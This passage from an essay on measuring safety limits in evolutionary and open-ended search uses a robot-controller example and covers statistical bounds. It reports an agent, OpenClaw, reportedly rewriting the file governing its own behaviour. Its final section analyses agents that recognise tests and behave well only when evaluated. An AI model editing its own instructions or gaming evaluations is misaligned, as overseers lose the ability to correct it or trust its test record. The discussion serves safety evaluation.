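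The number of pairs depends on what the company wants to know. In *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) evolved small programs to sort whole numbers into small, large and neither. Only three of their 1,000 runs found a perfect solution. At that rate, 20 runs have a 94 per cent chance of finding no perfect solution. Twenty pairs may therefore show how a boundary affects typical fitness, but they reveal almost nothing about whether it blocks a rare breakthrough.

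In each run, the company should measure the share of controllers that broke the limit during the search, which matters most when trials can do harm. It should also measure the share of final controllers that break the limit in new encounters not used in selection. This shows how unreliable the search's own check is, and it can be high even if the search recorded no violations. The company should also record the severity of each violation, since 11 newtons and 60 newtons are very different.

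Best fitness should mean the fitness of the best permitted controller, measured again after the run. Selection favours lucky controllers, so the one that ranks first may have done so only because it was tested in the dirtiest flats.

To measure recovery, the company can lay a thick virtual carpet halfway through both runs and count the rounds until the best permitted controller reaches, say, 95 per cent of the score that a long, fresh search achieves on that carpet. The old score would be a poor target because carpet may be harder for any robot to clean. The company should also count violations during these rounds, since a controller that was gentle on a bare floor may push harder on carpet.

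### Measuring variety and novelty

Variety is harder to measure than fitness. If the search keeps a grid of behaviours, the company can use coverage (the share of cells filled) and the total fitness of the occupants, known as the quality-diversity score. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) first puts each fitness *fᵢ* on a scale from 0 to 1:

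score = Σ (*fᵢ* − *f*_min) / (*f*_max − *f*_min).

The company has to use the same minimum and maximum for both runs. Suppose one run ends with three controllers that collect 50, 75 and 100 grams, and the other with three that collect 10, 55 and 100. If the company scales each run by that run's own minimum and maximum, both runs score 1.5. On a common scale from 0 to 100 grams, they score 2.25 and 1.65.

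Violators should not count towards either score. The unbounded search may fill more cells, but some will hold controllers the company could never sell, some of which may have displaced permitted ones. The company can keep a second grid that stores the best permitted controller of each kind and does not influence the search. Such a grid also helps in comparing methods that have no grid of their own, which is why *Dominated Novelty Search* (2025) places the candidates from every method on one common grid.

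Very different archives can still have the same total score. For example, 100 controllers that collect 40 grams each have the same total as 50 that collect 80 grams each. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) uses an archive profile, which counts the cells above each level of fitness. Above 60 grams, the first archive has no cells and the second has 50.

Results also depend on how finely the engineer divides the grid. The Vendi score, one of the measures in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), needs no grid. It compares every pair of behaviours and estimates the effective number of different ones. Ten identical controllers score 1, ten completely different ones score 10, and five completely different controllers with two copies of each score 5. The score is exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities after dividing it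 by the number of controllers.

Luck inflates these measures as well. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) therefore uses a corrected score and reports the loss as a share of the original. If a collection scores 4,000 during the search and 3,400 on retesting, the loss is 15 per cent. If the loss is large, the company should also doubt the safety results, because a controller can get through 500 encounters by luck.

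None of this shows whether the search is still inventing things. The simplest check is to count how many new cells it fills per thousand controllers. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general definition, in which a search is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable. Novel means that later products keep getting harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable means that an observer who keeps studying the products gets better at predicting them. Learnability rules out a television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise, which is always new but doesn't help the viewer predict what comes next.

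The company could train a model to predict the behaviour of controllers from the first 100 rounds, then try it on later rounds. If the search is still inventive, the model's errors should grow, and retraining it on more rounds should shrink them. The test has to last long enough to show whether novelty is running out. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learned to handle 25 billion possible task variants in a simulated world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, so anyone who tested it for only a week could have thought the novelty was endless.

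### Reading the results as a trade-off curve

The company can now repeat the comparison with different methods and different simulated limits. These invented results are averages over all the seeds:

| Search | Final controllers that broke the 10-newton limit, per 1,000 | Quality-diversity score of the permitted ones |
|---|---|---|
| No boundary | 310 | 3,000 |
| Rejection above 10 newtons | 12 | 2,600 |
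| Rejection above 8 newtons | 2 | 2,100 |
| Two populations, limit of 10 newtons | 14 | 3,100 |
| Two populations, limit of 8 newtons | 2 | 2,700 |

Each row is a point on a graph of score against violations. The two-population search with a limit of 8 newtons scores higher than both versions of rejection and has no more violations than either. Only the two-population searches are left on the trade-off curve. Lowering the limit from 10 newtons to 8 avoids 12 violations per 1,000 and reduces the score by 400.

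The curve helps in choosing a method and a safety margin. As with the force limit, the company should set the highest acceptable rate before it sees the scores, then choose the best search that stays below that rate.

In this example the unbounded search also does worse on both counts than two populations with a limit of 10 newtons. This result is compatible with Varshney and Varshney's (2023) argument, in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, that safety always reduces creativity because any constraint shrinks the set of achievable combinations of quality and novelty. Their argument concerns an ideal system that reaches the best combinations available. They note that people are often more creative under constraints, which they treat as a separate, computational effect. An evolutionary search with a limited budget is closer to the human case, because it never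 reaches the ideal and violators can waste its budget, as the program that kept its whole memory did. We therefore need to measure how a boundary affects inventiveness, and it may turn out to increase it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the company tests 300 final controllers and none breaks the limit. If the true violation rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no violations would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 1 per cent. After *n* trials without a violation, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n*.

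A rate of 1 per cent would still mean about ten violations among the next 1,000 controllers. To lower the bound to one violation in a million encounters, the company needs about three million encounters without a violation. If it then sold 10,000 robots that each met people five times a day, that bound would still allow about 18 violations a year.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but evolved controllers seldom are. If the 300 controllers belong to ten families whose members all behave alike, the company has in effect tested only ten controllers, and the bound rises to 26 per cent. As in any simulation, the encounters also have to resemble real ones.

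Even a sound bound applies only to the population that the company tested. Ferguson and Lalejini showed how quickly a population's prospects can change. They took one of their three successful runs, saved the whole population at every generation, and restarted evolution 100 times from each save. One per cent of the restarts from generation 38 found a perfect solution, compared with 40 per cent of those from generation 39. The change was not visible, because the best program still passed 75 per cent of its tests and the leading family line was the same. The original run found its solution 36 generations later.

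They studied success, but a violation could become likely in the same hidden way. A controller that never presses too hard might acquire a change that makes a dangerous descendant far more probable, and no test of the controller's own behaviour would reveal the change. In a slower example, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) describes twelve populations of bacteria that lived for years alongside citrate, a food they could not use. After 15 years, one population evolved the ability to use it.

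The company therefore has to test again before each release and correct for the repeated testing. Each 95 per cent bound has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so over 20 independent releases the chance that every bound holds could be as low as 36 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that all 20 of its 1 per cent bounds hold, the company needs about 600 clean trials per release instead of 300.

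### Three tests for open-ended search

These measures suit a search with a known goal. For open-ended search, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed some tests of their own in 2020.

One test builds on an "innovation engine", a system that evolved images to fill the categories of an image-recognition network. The experimenter lists desired and forbidden categories, and the search must find high-scoring images for every desired category without ever discovering one for a forbidden category. For example, it might have to fill "violin" without ever producing a rifle, even one it later discards. The search may choose which images to breed from, so it might succeed by using information about how categories are related, for instance by not breeding from anything long and thin. If a route to a violin runs through something the network classifies as a rifle, the search must find another route or fail. The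 test therefore directly measures how much gaps in the permitted region hinder the search.

Nobody appears to have published results from this test. It would be worth running because it is inexpensive, can't hurt anyone, and would measure how much control and creativity conflict.

A simpler proposal is to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without trying one that drives the robot into a wall. *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022) came close to this with a simulated robot that collected different ways of walking inside a circular safe area. Ordinary quality-diversity methods chose behaviours at random, and the robot wandered deep into the dangerous area. The new method chose behaviours more carefully and used a recovery policy to bring the robot back. With this method, the robot rarely stepped outside the safe area, and the researchers never had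 to rescue it.

*Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023) moved the approach to a real robot. Versions without recovery lasted about 100 trials on average before the robot left its zone, which ended the run. The full method favoured behaviours that it predicted to be both safe and novel. The experiments also suggest that variety can protect a robot, because the robot got stuck in corners and hit obstacles when it had only a poor and narrow collection of behaviours to draw on. Both studies tolerated a few steps outside the zone, whereas the proposed test allows no crashes. The benchmark by Kim and colleagues did test a limit of zero violations, but it searched for the best candidate rather than many different ones.

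The last proposal is to run a search for a while, fork it into several copies with different seeds, and see how much their results differ. Ferguson and Lalejini ran this kind of experiment with their restarts, although they used it to explain success, not to judge safety. The company could copy the design by saving its population every 100 rounds, running 100 copies from each save, and counting how many end with controllers that break the limit. If that share jumped between rounds 200 and 300, the company would restart from round 250 to narrow down the cause.

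Forking takes a lot of computation, and Ferguson and Lalejini point out that it can't be used to steer the run being examined, because the restarts take longer than letting the run finish. The company has an easier task, since it can pause before a release and fork the current population in the simulator. If no copy breaks the limit, however, there is nothing to compare, and 100 clean copies still leave an upper bound of 3 per cent on the chance that a copy will break it.

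Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest evolving in a crude simulator and testing in a more accurate one, as a cheap substitute for moving to the real world. The company could do this before it buys a dummy hand.

### Evaluating systems that improve themselves

The robot's planning agent needs further tests because it keeps changing after release. Gong and colleagues propose measuring risk at four levels: the current system, each accepted update, the whole series of updates, and the system's descendants. They warn against counting untested descendants as safe.

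To test whether learning changes an agent's risk, the company could start two identical copies and freeze part of one. It might let one copy write notes for a month and stop the other from writing any, then give both the same jobs and safety tests. If only the copy with notes starts bumping into people, the notes are probably the cause. But this comparison doesn't capture how an agent's behavior changes the situations it meets. A second trial, in which each copy's actions affect what happens to it next, would include that effect.

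They also suggest checking whether selection favours harmful updates. Suppose an agent proposes two updates, one that leads to harmful actions 10 per cent of the time and one that does so 30 per cent of the time. The average is 20 per cent, so an approval process that always picks the second adds 10 percentage points of risk. A company can calculate this only if it keeps and tests the updates it rejected, which most would be tempted to delete. The calculation helps a company decide what to fix, because improving the proposals does little good if the approval process tends to select the dangerous ones.

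The company may also replace the model that scores its safety tests, and a better result may then only mean that the new judge is more lenient. Gong and colleagues propose having the old and new judges score the same saved versions of the system to show how the judges differ. Another of their experiments would give an agent a bad piece of feedback, let it learn for a while, then remove the feedback and check whether the harm persists. Their survey only proposes these experiments, and several of its designs need more record-keeping than developers may be willing to do.

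### Whether an open-ended search can be bounded

Some researchers doubt that any such tests can be enough. In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that existing safety frameworks alone are unlikely to cope with open-ended systems. They start from Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which an open-ended system keeps making things that are harder to predict. People who judge such a system safe today therefore can't foresee what it will make later, and their judgement may no longer hold. They add that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third.

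They also describe a real case of drift, in which OpenClaw, an AI agent, reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behaviour. People noticed the change in its conduct only two weeks later. A test before release would not have caught this.

The argument is a convincing case against one-off certificates. A lasting boundary may still be possible, though, because the behaviour that matters can be predictable even when most of a product's behaviour isn't. Suppose the robot is so light, and its motor so weak, that it can't press on anyone with more than 8 newtons. The search may find routes no engineer would have imagined, but none of them will break the force limit. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply failures of alignment. The weak motor would not stop the robot from tripping someone, however, and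 neither would any other limit on force alone.

The triangle also applies only to a search that is already as good as it can be. Most searches are not, so a better method can improve safety and novelty together at the same speed. Two populations in the invented results improved this way. Sheth and colleagues illustrate the triangle with OpenClaw's library of add-on skills, which grew past 5,400 while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. This is one case of growth outpacing security, and it doesn't show that growth must do so.

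Evolution is also often repeatable. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many experiments in which biologists let identical or related populations evolve under the same conditions. The populations often changed in similar ways, especially in overall fitness. *Extending evolutionary forecasts across bacterial species* (Pentz, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions about evolution. As predicted, two more species of bacteria repeatedly evolved a wrinkled form that builds films, mostly through mutations in the expected group of genes. *Beyond Fixation* reports that populations under the same selection reached very similar genetic states even when they began from different founders.

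This is encouraging for the company, which needs to predict types of behaviour, not exact weights. If ten searches that reward robots only for picking up dirt all produce robots that brush against people, an eleventh probably will too, and the company can prepare for it.

But the same research shows where forecasts fail. Blount and colleagues found that repeatability declines as populations' histories diverge, and that populations with similar fitness in their usual surroundings often differ more in new ones. Similarly, robot controllers that perform equally well in the simulator may perform unequally in real homes. Only one of the twelve bacterial populations evolved the ability to use citrate, and nobody could have predicted this from the other eleven. An ethical boundary has to hold in rare cases as well as usual ones, so evidence about what evolution usually does can only partly support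 it.

Hughes and colleagues reach a more hopeful view from the same definition. They think superhuman AI will have to be open-ended because it must discover things nobody has taught it, and that people will need such discoveries to manage new risks. They also argue that safety is partly built in. If a system's products become too strange for people to understand, the system is no longer learnable to them, and so no longer open-ended to them. A designer who wants an open-ended system therefore has a reason to keep it understandable to people. This argument is true but limited, because people can understand a new poison and still be harmed by it.

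The Sheth and Hughes groups agree more about the state of the science than their papers' titles imply. Hughes and colleagues say that directing an open-ended system while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem, and *OMNI* (2023), which introduces an open-ended learning method, says much the same about using such algorithms safely. The two groups disagree about the order of work. Sheth and colleagues want the safety questions answered before large-scale deployment, while Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness developed together, because the right safeguards may depend on how the system works. A company could satisfy both groups by developing the two together in a simulator and releasing nothing until the safeguards pass testing.

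### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements rely on a system behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. A controller with 200 weights can't recognise that it is being tested, although it may still respond to some quirk of the test, as Ofria's digital organisms did. A language-model agent may work out that it is in a test, and Gong and colleagues note that such systems may change their behaviour when they expect an evaluation or further training.

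A clean test record can be misleading if an agent recognises tests. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, but recognises 95 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It has a 47 per cent chance of completing 300 tests without breaking the rule. If it does, the company would report an upper bound of 1 per cent for an agent whose real rate is 5 per cent. More tests of the same kind would eventually expose this agent, but not one that recognised every test.

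Gong and colleagues recommend secret test cases, isolated test environments and limits on what the system can learn about its evaluators. Secrecy helps, but isolation may reveal the test, because a simulated home with no visitors and no internet connection doesn't look much like a real one. The company can compare its test results with records from real homes. A higher rate of violations in real homes would show that the test results were misleading. By then somebody may have been hurt, so the first robots should go to a few homes whose owners have agreed to the trial, and should have limits on speed and force that the agent can't change.
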